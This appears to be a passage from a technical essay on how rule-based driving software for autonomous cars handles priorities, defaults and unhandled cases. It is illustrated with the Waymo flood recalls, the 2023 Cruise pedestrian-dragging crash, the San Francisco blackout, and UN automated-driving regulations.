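*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that first looks for a trajectory meeting every requirement. If there is none, it gives up the lowest-ranked group of requirements, then only the next group up, then both, before moving to a higher group. It stops at the first combination that allows a trajectory, so it gives up an important requirement only when giving up all the lower-ranked ones is not enough. In one simulated street with a parked vehicle, a moving vehicle and a pedestrian, the car could keep its distance from all three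 only by breaking the lowest-ranked requirement, a minimum speed.

In another scene, this method made the car stop behind a parked vehicle and stay there. This was correct under the ranking, because only the minimum speed rule had to be relaxed. Xiao and colleagues considered the result undesirable, so they also relaxed the lane-keeping rule, and the car drove round the vehicle. Their ranking was wrong for this scene, just as an engineer's rule list might be.

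The ranking was also very strict when used to grade trajectories. Violations were scored from 0 to 1, and one hand-drawn trajectory violated the clearance from moving vehicles by only 0.01. It failed because an alternative trajectory kept that clearance, even though the alternative violated the minimum speed by 0.742. Giving two requirements equal rank lets the planner trade one for the other, but an engineer then has to choose their weights.

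Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid the search through combinations by turning a complete ranking into a single reward. Each requirement the trajectory meets earns points:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a^{N-i+1}\,\mathrm{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{\rho_i}{N}\right), \qquad a > 2.$$

Here requirement 1 is the most important, and $\rho_i$ measures how comfortably the trajectory meets requirement $i$, on a scale from $-a/2$ to $a/2$. The step function is 1 if the trajectory meets the requirement and 0 if not. With $a = 2.01$ and three requirements, meeting them is worth 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 points. The first is worth more than the other two together, so meeting both of those cannot make up for a collision. The small second term ranks trajectories that meet the same requirements.

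The planner first scores 7,776 rough trajectories and then refines the best one. Veer and colleagues tested it in simulation with one ranking of six requirements, from avoiding collisions down to obeying speed limits. When a stationary car blocked the lane and the self-driving car was going too fast to stop, it moved into the next lane. When another car was alongside, it moved onto the hard shoulder. At a lower speed, it stopped. The six-rule program would need a separate rule for the shoulder and a way to recognise when braking is no longer enough.

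Each plan took about 0.1 seconds on average, and at most 0.133, on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The planner replaces the step function with a smooth curve to make the refinement possible, so the ranking can become imprecise when a trajectory only just meets a requirement. The refinement may also miss the best trajectory. A more serious limitation is that Veer and colleagues assume the planner knows how the other vehicles will move.

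### What a better choice costs

That assumption matters in the example of the concrete block. If the car spends 3 seconds in the oncoming lane while another car approaches at 20 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 120 metres, so the sensors must be right about at least that much road. If they miss the other car and two cars of equal weight collide head-on without braking, each one's speed changes by 20 m/s, compared with 8.9 m/s for a car that brakes and hits the block. If harm grows with the square of this change, the head-on collision does five times as much harm in each of the two cars. On these figures, swerving is the better choice only if the chance of such a collision is below about 10%. Swerving is also a poor choice if the sensors have mistaken a plastic bag for a concrete block.

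The 2019 rulebook compares trajectories as if their outcomes were certain. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks* and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, both from 2026, extend the comparison to uncertain outcomes. This is the right direction, but the planner then depends on good probabilities as well as good predictions, and probabilities are harder to check than distances.

Reviewing these programs is harder too. An engineer can read the priorities in a rulebook as easily as a rule list, but also has to check how the code measures each requirement. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 requirements for grading trajectories. The ones for turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no trajectory can violate, and two others measure how closely the car follows a recorded drive, which is neither a legal nor a safety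 requirement. The paper discloses this in an appendix, but someone who saw only the violation count would think the program had checked the turn signals.

*REINS* (November 2026) describes a planner with 1,023 rules, which software compiled from a language model's descriptions. The planner retrieves two or three relevant rules at a time, so a person can easily read the rules that applied at any moment. But retrieval is a hidden guard, like the ignore rules in Kikot's planner, because a rule has no effect if the planner fails to retrieve it.

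### Where the braking rule still belongs

A simple braking rule avoids most of these drawbacks and has little disadvantage in town. A car moving at $v$ m/s travels $v$ metres during the one-second swerve round the block and needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop. These distances are equal at 16 m/s (58 km/h). Below that speed, full braking takes less distance than the swerve, so swerving can't avoid anything that braking would hit. On a wet road that halves both the braking and the sideways acceleration, the two distances are equal at about 11 m/s (41 km/h). At higher speeds, only steering avoids the collision at some distances, such as 20 to 25 metres for a car doing 20 m/s on a dry road.

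For these cases, the programmer could add one exception to rule 1, so that the car brakes fully unless the planner has already found a collision-free path and checked that the other lane is empty. The car should brake while the planner searches for that path, rather than delay braking as Uber's test cars did. If the search takes 0.133 seconds, the longest time Veer and colleagues measured, a car that starts braking at 20 m/s is 17.4 metres from the block when the search ends and is still travelling at 18.9 m/s. It can then release the brakes and steer round the block with a sideways acceleration of 4.7 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². If the planner finds no safe path, the car keeps braking, so the search has not delayed its stop.

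## Defaults that let the car drive on

An exception to rule 1 or a better ranking of outcomes helps only if the software has detected that something is wrong. Otherwise, the six-rule program applies its default rule and the car drives on. Because the default always supplies an action, the program never halts with an error message in an unhandled case (a situation for which no rule gives an adequate response).

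### Four kinds of unhandled case

A programmer can leave out a combination of facts, write a guard too narrowly, give the program no fact that could represent the situation, or choose too weak an action. The six-rule program has all four faults.

| Fault | Example | What the car does | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule for the combination | a parked van ahead and a bus in the next lane | drives at the van until rule 1 brakes | add a rule for waiting |
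| A guard that misses the case | a traffic light that has lost power | crosses the junction at the speed limit | widen the guard of rule 2 |
| No fact for the situation | a flooded lane | drives into the water at the speed limit | detect water, then write a rule |
| Too weak an action | a lorry ahead that is losing its load | follows at the usual gap | drop much further back |

In California, drivers must treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign. Rule 2 covers traffic lights, but its guard checks only for red ones. If the perception software already reports dark lights, an engineer can correct the guard in a minute. Adding a check for water takes far longer, because someone must first collect recordings of flooded roads and train the perception software on them.

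Fixing one fault may only expose another. Suppose the engineers add the presence of water to the program's facts and write the rule "if there is water on the road, slow down". The car still ends up in the flood, now because the rule makes it slow down rather than stop.

### Why the usual default is to keep going

If the default rule were "otherwise, stop", the six-rule car would never leave the kerb on an empty road, because no guard is true there. It would also stop in its lane whenever the van it was following turned off, with traffic coming up behind.

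When no guard is true, the situation is nearly always normal. Suppose the default rule controls the car for 36 minutes of every hour, and once in 1,000 hours something that no rule covers goes wrong for ten seconds. The default is then the wrong choice for 10 of the 2.16 million seconds it is in control, or about one in 216,000.

However, that is an average over all the moments when the default acts, and the program can't identify the bad ones. The programmer wanted the default to act only when nothing is wrong, but five false guards guarantee this only if every possible danger makes at least one guard true. An empty dry street and an empty street under half a metre of water both give five false guards, so the program must choose the same action for both. Changing the thresholds or the order of the rules doesn't help, because neither gives the program any information about water.

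### Absence of evidence in logic programs

Prolog has the same assumption built in. It treats any statement it cannot prove as false, which programmers call negation as failure. In the Prolog version of the six rules, the query `action(A)` reaches `keep_lane` only after Prolog has failed to prove each guard above it. Prolog may fail to prove `red_light` because the light is green or because mud on the camera has kept any fact about the light from arriving, and it treats both cases the same way. If the programmer never declared `red_light` as a fact that can come and go, most Prolog systems stop with an error instead, which at least reveals that something is missing.

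Negation as failure works well when records are complete. If a railway timetable lists no train at 3 a.m., a traveller can conclude that there isn't one. A car never has complete facts about the road. When crossing traffic hid a police officer from a Waymo car, the car moved off as if there were no signal. Uber's software made a related error when it treated an object with no recorded positions as stationary.

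The logic language s(CASP), in which Kothawade and colleagues wrote their driving rules, has two kinds of negation. The expression `not flooded(Lane)` is true if the program can't prove that the lane is flooded, while `-flooded(Lane)` is true only if the program can prove that it isn't. A programmer can therefore choose between two rules:

```prolog
% safe unless known to be unsafe
may_enter(Lane) :- not flooded(Lane).

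% unsafe unless known to be safe
may_enter(Lane) :- -flooded(Lane).
```

If the program has no information about the lane, the first rule lets the car in and the second keeps it out.

Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)*, use the language to fly a simulated drone. They introduce it with the example of a dock that the drone should assume is safe unless it has concrete information to the contrary:

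```prolog
safe(dock) :- not unsafe(dock).
unsafe(dock) :- not safe(dock).
```

The first line alone would express that assumption. Kimbrell and colleagues themselves point out that adding the second line makes the definition circular, and that without other information the program has two consistent "worlds", one in which the dock is safe and one in which it is unsafe. The queries "is the dock safe?" and "is the dock unsafe?" both succeed, because s(CASP) needs only one world in which the answer is yes, so a drone that ran only the first query would land.

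Another of their examples has a guard that is too narrow. It defines a location as unsafe only if it is both on fire and in a no-fly zone, so a burning dock outside a no-fly zone doesn't count as unsafe. They probably meant that either condition was enough, which would take two rules. These lines only illustrate the language and may not be part of the program that flies the drone.

That program does have a permissive default. It treats an action as legal if it is physically possible and no constraint forbids it. The program first looks for a legal action that brings the drone closer to its goal, and if it finds none, it selects from all the legal actions. The drone completed five kinds of task in simulation, including deliveries and spraying garden beds. In at least one of them, the simulator, not a camera, supplied the facts about objects, so that test provides little evidence about what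 happens when a fact is missing.

### The price of "unsafe unless known to be safe"

The stricter kind of rule sometimes has only minor drawbacks. If the guard of rule 2 were "there is a traffic light ahead that is not known to be green, or a stop sign", it would cover red lights, dark lights and any that the camera can't read. The car would make some unnecessary stops, but they would be at a stop line, where other drivers expect cars to stop.

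Applied to the road surface, the same principle costs much more. The car may then drive only as fast as allows it to stop within the stretch of road it has confirmed to be safe. If it can confirm only 15 metres on a rainy night and brakes at 4 m/s², its top speed is

$$\sqrt{2 \times 4 \times 15} = 11.0 \text{ m/s},$$

or 39 km/h. Passengers might accept that, but there would also be false alarms. Suppose the software wrongly fails to confirm one 50-metre stretch of road in 100,000. A 10-kilometre trip has 200 such stretches, so one trip in 500 includes a needless stop. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). At that rate its cars would stop for nothing about 1,000 times a week.

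A program can also treat "unknown" as a separate value and collect more information before it decides. Kimbrell and colleagues' drone does this when inspecting an object, taking more pictures until it can identify the object. A drone can hover while it does so, whereas a car on a fast road can slow down for a better look but can't wait indefinitely, because there is traffic behind it.

### A flooded lane in the six-rule program

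Suppose the six-rule car is on a road with a limit of 40 mph (64 km/h), and half a metre of water covers the road ahead. The water is flat and the program doesn't count it as an object, so there is no time to collision and the guard of rule 1 is false. There is no red light, stop sign, person or slower vehicle. The guard of rule 5 is also false, because only an object can block a lane. The default rule therefore applies, and the car enters the water at 40 mph. When the water slows the car, the default rule increases the power because the car is now below the speed limit.

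The car had enough time to stop. Braking at 4 m/s², a realistic rate for a wet road, it needed 40 metres, and a driver in daylight could have seen the water from much further away.

Other traffic may not keep the six-rule car out of the water. If the driver ahead slows down and drives through the water, rule 4 makes the car follow. If another car has stalled in the water, the lane counts as blocked, and rule 5 steers into the next lane, which may be clear only because other drivers are avoiding the water.

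### Recall 26E026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio. The water washed the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month. On 24 April, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, numbered 26E026, which covers 3,791 vehicles.

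Unlike the six-rule car, Waymo's car detected the water. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA says the car recognised the flood as potentially impassable and continued at reduced speed. It describes the defect as a tendency to slow without stopping for such flooding on higher-speed roads. So the software had a fact for water and a response to it, but the response was too weak. The report doesn't explain why the car kept going, or whether engineers had written the response by hand.

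Slowing down makes sense for shallow water, because tyres lose their grip on it at speed. It is much less useful in deep water. A car of mass $m$ and floor area $A$ floats when the water rises above its floor by

$$\frac{m}{\rho A} = \frac{2{,}200}{1{,}000 \times 8} = 0.28 \text{ metres},$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water, the car weighs 2.2 tonnes and the cabin stays dry. Speed doesn't appear in the formula. A rule that covers both puddles and floods has to use the depth of the water, and the programmer has to decide what the car should do when the depth is unknown.

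As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the range of roads, weather and speeds in which its cars may drive themselves. It applied this remedy to every affected car on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall report mentions no change in what a car does when it reaches a flood.

The effect of such a remedy depends on how many floods it avoids. If the cars would otherwise meet $n$ flooded fast roads, the restrictions avoid a share $c$ of them, and a car that meets one drives in with probability $q$, the expected number of cars in the water is

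$$n(1 - c)q.$$

Narrower limits increase $c$, and a better response reduces $q$. If there are 50 floods, restrictions avoid 90% of them, and cars always drive into the rest, five cars still end up in the water.

Waymo could keep its cars off all freeways after cars drove into work zones, because freeways are on the map. Floods are harder to avoid because someone has to predict them. A restriction based on forecasts and alerts is another case of "safe unless known to be unsafe", because the cars keep driving until a warning arrives.

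### Floods after the recall

On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio incident, an empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's own triggers took effect. AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026) reports that one weather station recorded 4.27 inches (108 mm) of rain in two hours. Another Waymo car drove a journalist into flooded streets several times that day before leaving her stranded. Waymo suspended its service in six southern cities.

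NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy that would follow the interim one. It is unclear whether Waymo has filed it. In late November, the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still mentioned only the tighter weather limits and the software safeguards that Waymo had said in May it was working on.

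In San Francisco on 18 November, the cars caused trouble by stopping. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet before it suspended service shortly after 11 a.m. Even so, the mayor counted at least five cars immobile in flooded streets during the storm. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes one that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get round it, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Waymo's staff needed half an hour to move another car remotely. One passenger said he had been in his car for an hour and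 a half and that it had pulled over about ten times at flooded streets.

This behaviour is close to "unsafe unless known to be safe", but it doesn't show that Waymo had corrected the defect. The recall concerns higher-speed roads, and these were city streets, where the cars may always have stopped for water. Traffic Technology Today reports that in early May a Waymo car in Austin stalled at water that drivers in the next lane crossed without difficulty.

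When forecasters predicted more storms for the following week, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the flooding. The company wrote that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads". A car in the depot cannot drive into a flood or block a street, but it also carries no passengers, and the method works only for storms that are forecast.

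## Defaults that stop the car or pull it over

A programmer can also make the car stop whenever the software can't tell what is going on. This takes a separate rule, such as "if a sensor has failed or a necessary fact is missing, stop", because the default also governs ordinary driving on an empty road. The best place for the rule is directly below rule 1. If it were just above the default, a higher rule would often apply first. For example, a car whose camera has failed would follow a van ahead of it, possibly through a red light.

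A stop rule with a guard misses dangers for which the program has no fact, such as a flooded lane. The programmer also has to specify where the car stops and who decides what it does next.

### The minimal risk condition

A minimal risk condition is the state a driverless car tries to reach when it can't continue its trip. BSI, the British standards body, defines it in the vocabulary entry *Minimal risk condition* (2020) as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might need it because the car breaks down mechanically, its driving software fails, it goes outside its operating limits, or a driver doesn't respond to a request to take over.

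BSI's January 2020 definition referred to a state in which a collision is as unlikely as possible. The June version requires only that stopping reduces the risk. It doesn't restrict where the car stops, so a car standing on a railway crossing with its brakes on would still count as stable and stopped.

Under proposed guidance for a new UN regulation, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, according to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. The software can also ask the driver, if there is one, to take over. Each response suits some situations and is dangerous in others.

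| Response | Where it suits | Where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | after a collision, when someone may be under the car | on a railway crossing or in a fast freeway lane |
| Pull over | a failing sensor on a road with a wide shoulder | with a person under the car |
| Hand control to a person | the operating limits end in a few kilometres | the driver is asleep or looking at a phone |

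A train doing 22 m/s (79 km/h) and braking at 1 m/s² needs 242 metres to stop, so a car with a failing sensor should clear the crossing before it stops. On a freeway, other drivers have a better chance of avoiding a stopped car, but it may not be enough. Suppose a driver doing 30 m/s at night realises only 80 metres away that the car ahead isn't moving. After a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, 35 metres remain, and full braking at 8 m/s² lowers the impact speed to

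$$\sqrt{30^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 35} = 18.4 \text{ m/s}.$$

The risk also grows the longer the car stays stopped in the lane. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane and the car is there for 20 minutes, about 333 drivers have to notice it. If one driver in 10,000 fails to, the chance of a collision is about 3%. Pulling over shortens the time in the lane, but the car has to move to do so, perhaps relying on the sensors that have just failed.

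If a driver needs 8 seconds to look up and understand the scene before taking control, a car doing 30 m/s travels 240 metres first. That delay is acceptable when the map shows the end of the operating limits far ahead, but not when a lorry has just shed its load. Even Uber's safety driver in Tempe, whose job was to watch the road, reacted too late.

A driverless taxi has no driver on board to help the software, so companies employ remote staff. A British paper for the UN, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the software keeps driving, from remote driving, in which the person controls the car. Both require a working connection and someone free to respond.

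### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise was the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its cars, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. A pedestrian walked onto the crossing on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

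In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Parts of Exponent's report are heavily redacted.

| Seconds from impact | Speed of Cruise car (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | pedestrian steps onto the crossing; car keeps accelerating |
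| −5.3 | 13.5 | she leaves the car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | she enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| −0.41 | – | software predicts a collision |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | software sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | 18.6 | front bumper hits her; software registers a side impact |
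| 0.23 | – | left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | car stops |
| 1.83 | – | car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | – | wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | car comes to its final stop |

The car could physically have stopped in time, although Cruise's public summary said it "unavoidably struck her". That description is fair only as a comparison with a human driver, who could hardly have reacted in 0.78 seconds. At 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s), full braking at 8 m/s² takes 4.2 metres, which leaves more than 2 metres, or 0.28 seconds, for delay. Exponent also concluded that the car would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

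The time to collision at that moment was 0.8 seconds, so a braking rule with a threshold of 1.5 seconds would have acted if the software had detected her properly, but Cruise's software was no longer tracking her reliably. The software detected something in the road and made an emergency stop in case it was a person. Koopman counts that as a correct response, but the car braked hard only after the impact.

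A simple yielding rule might have prevented the second collision. The car sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian was in its lane, because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires a driver approaching someone on a crossing to slow down or do something else to protect that person. Rule 3 of the six-rule program would have made the car yield as long as she was on the crossing, including while she stood in the Nissan's lane.

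### How the software chose to pull over

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed as recall 23E086, the software's Collision Detection Subsystem detected collisions and determined whether the car would pull over or stay put. This depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over. The report doesn't specify whether engineers had written these conditions by hand.

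A list of two rules could fail in the same way:

- If the front of the car has hit a person, stay stopped.
- After any other collision, pull over.

Write $C$ for "there has been a collision", $P$ for "the car hit a person" and $F$ for "the impact was at the front". The car pulls over when

$$C \wedge \neg(P \wedge F).$$

The software had classified the impact as a side collision, so $F$ was false and the default for collisions applied. The rules were in a sensible order, and swapping them would only have made the car pull over after every collision.

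The software misclassified the impact because it relied on what it had tracked just beforehand, when the pedestrian was so close and so low that the car's body hid much of her from the laser scanners. According to Cruise's recall report, the problem could occur whenever the car hit a pedestrian lying low in its path.

Because of a map error, the car also did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Cruise describes the error as a contributing factor, not a leading cause. Since the car was already in that lane, pulling over would have achieved little even if nobody had been under the car.

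The two kinds of negation in s(CASP) give the programmer a choice here too:

```prolog
% pull over if the program cannot prove someone is underneath
pull_over :- collision, not person_under_car.

% pull over only if the program can prove nobody is underneath
pull_over :- collision, -person_under_car.
```

Under the stricter rule, a car that can't reliably see the space beneath it stays put after every collision until someone checks. It therefore blocks a lane after many minor bumps. On a city street, a blocked lane is a minor problem compared with driving over a person, but on a fast freeway a long wait can cause another crash.

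### Why reaching a minimal risk condition was inadequate

The Cruise car stopped for a twentieth of a second, which is half of one planning cycle at ten cycles per second. It then started moving again to reach a better place to stop, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Koopman's main objection is that a minimal risk condition is a stable stop, which doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. SAE J3016, the industry document that defines the term, excludes safety from its scope. A programmer who checks only whether the car has reached an acceptable place to stop can overlook what happens on the way there. Koopman would require the car to locate every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it, before it moves at all.

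The software had tracked a pedestrian until another car hit her a few feet away, lost her, and then registered a collision involving its own car. That was enough evidence to infer that she was probably still close by. The planner therefore needs the same kind of memory as in the case of the police officer hidden by traffic. Its guard should be "a pedestrian was close by before the collision and the software has not located her since".

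A side camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped early because her body resisted its motion and a wheel began to spin, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. The software still had not identified a person under the car. Without that fault, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

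Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote assistance. Cruise's assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact. They could see the pedestrian on the bonnet and hear the bumps, but the car was already pulling over. If it had stayed where it was for even ten seconds, an assistant would have had a chance to keep it there.

An assistant can also misjudge a scene, as the one in Novi did with the school bus, and Cruise initially classified this crash as minor based on its remote staff's reports. But a wrong answer from an assistant would have left the pedestrian no worse off than the software's immediate decision to move did.

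Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road quickly. He offers no direct evidence, but Cruise had an incentive to do so, because residents notice stranded taxis, while the opposite mistake, moving when the car should stay stopped, is rare. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives a million miles a week would average one every ten weeks to two years.

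### The remedy, and what became of Cruise

The recall covered all 950 units of Cruise's driverless software that included the Collision Detection Subsystem. Cruise updated the subsystem and reported that the new version would have kept the car still on 2 October. It immediately installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before resuming service. It is unclear from the report whether staying still became the default after every collision or only after ones like this.

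Cruise lost its permits largely because of how it told regulators about the crash. The California DMV suspended them on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise played, or tried to play, a full video in its meetings with officials but did not point out the dragging, and a poor internet connection probably made the video hard to see in three of the meetings. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise intended to deceive. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

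Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October. The chief executive and several other leaders left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and combine Cruise's engineering work with its own on driver assistance.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Two years after the crash, stopped Waymo cars blocked traffic in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of the cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

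*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. But a car would sometimes request confirmation before it crossed, and a human answers these requests, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

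On that Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the wait times, so the 7,000 crossings don't show how often the system failed. A 1% failure rate would mean about 70 blocked junctions.

Waymo says the outage was the main cause of the gridlock, which is plausible because hundreds of signals were out and police officers had to direct traffic by hand. No independent measurement separates the effect of the waiting cars from that of the dark signals. The evidence supports the claim that the cars made the gridlock worse, but not that they caused it alone.

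### Why a harmless wait becomes a queue

The effect of fleet size follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose $N$ cars are in the affected area and each car, while driving, sends $\lambda$ requests per minute. There are $s$ assistants, who each answer $\mu$ requests per minute. If the cars send requests faster than the assistants can answer them, the number of stationary cars grows until about

$$N - \frac{s\mu}{\lambda}$$

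of them are waiting. At that point, the remaining cars send requests exactly as fast as the assistants answer them.

Suppose each car meets a dark signal every two minutes and asks for confirmation at one in ten, so $\lambda$ is 0.05 requests per minute. Ten assistants, each taking half a minute per request, can answer 20 a minute. With 100 cars, there are 5 requests a minute, and a typical car waits about half a minute. With 600 cars, under the same rule and with no faults in any car, about 400 can keep driving while 200 stand still, each for an average of ten minutes.

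The longer wait also affects more of the road. In a lane used by 400 vehicles an hour, a half-minute stop delays about three vehicles and a ten-minute stop about 67. At 7 metres per vehicle, those 67 form a queue almost 500 metres long, which can reach back through several junctions and hold up traffic that was not going to pass the stationary car.

A test with one car can't reveal this delay, because other cars' requests cause it. Ordinary breakdowns are also a poor guide, because flat tyres happen at different times, while a power cut makes the same guard true in hundreds of cars within minutes. Planning for the average number of requests therefore leaves too few assistants during a power cut.

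In this example, either adding five assistants or halving the share of signals at which cars ask for help would clear the queue. Waymo's main change was to start sending its cars information about regional power outages, so that they could cross dark signals more decisively and ask for help less often. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and update its training for police and fire crews.

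Information about an outage helps because it changes how likely a "dark" reading is to be correct. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 10,000 is dark, and the cameras misread one lit signal in 10,000 as dark. About half of the "dark" readings are then wrong. A car that trusts a wrong reading may stop at a red light and then drive into traffic that has a green one, so asking a person is sensible. If nine signals in ten have lost power, only about one "dark" reading in 90,000 is wrong, and asking adds almost nothing.

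However, the outage information has to be current. If the cars still assume an outage after the power returns, half of their "dark" readings are wrong again, and nobody is checking them.

During the outage, Waymo eventually suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. This decision used the number of stuck cars, which was not available to any single car. A fleet operator could automate such a decision by sending cars away from the area once the queue for assistance passes a limit. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that service was back to normal by Sunday evening.

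### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself while a person is available to take over. It has been in force since January 2021, and the UN treaty record lists 57 parties. A revision that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

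The regulation treats an imminent collision separately from a trip that the car can't continue. WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features* quotes its definition of an imminent collision risk: a situation in which braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent the collision. The car then performs an emergency manoeuvre to avoid the collision or make it less severe. For a stationary obstacle, the corresponding time to collision is

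$$\frac{v}{2 \times 5}.$$

This is 1.5 seconds at 15 m/s, the same as the threshold of rule 1, but 3.6 seconds at 130 km/h. Uber's 2018 test cars delayed braking in an emergency.

A minimal risk manoeuvre is slower. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car may begin to stop by itself after ten seconds, and it aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². From 130 km/h, the car travels 524 metres during those ten seconds and the stop. Under the original text, the car stopped in its own lane, which made sense at that version's limit of 60 km/h but is much more dangerous at 130 km/h. The provisions for lane changes let the car reach a safer place.

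### The new UN regulation on automated driving

Regulation 157 doesn't cover cars like Waymo's, which have no driver. A broader regulation, No. 185, will cover automated driving systems in general. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved it in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports, but it was not in force at the end of November. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's parties six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. A UN official expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

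The drafters replaced "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", which better describes a car stopped in a traffic lane. The regulation specifies when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. It relies mostly on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety argument and monitoring in service, with fewer fixed pass-or-fail tests. Engineers can therefore treat a railway crossing differently from a quiet street, but two approved cars may also respond differently to the same collision.

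According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE, the engineering body behind J3016, pointed out in April 2026 that the draft required no report when a car reached its minimal risk condition in an unsafe location or when conflicts occurred on the way. A manufacturer might therefore not have to report a car that stopped on rail tracks, although it would have to report one that failed to stop when necessary.

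British papers from September and October list further questions, including what a car must do after reaching its risk condition. They also suggest requirements for a car that expects remote support and doesn't get it. As the San Francisco outage showed, a car that waits indefinitely for an answer in effect blocks the junction by default. A time limit would help if the action that follows it is safe, such as treating the junction as a four-way stop and crossing when the way is clear, or pulling over before the junction.

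The rules for handing control to a driver are also unfinished. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that a car should end the handover and stop if the driver is still not ready when the available time runs out. They also proposed letting the software take back control if the driver begins to steer unsafely.

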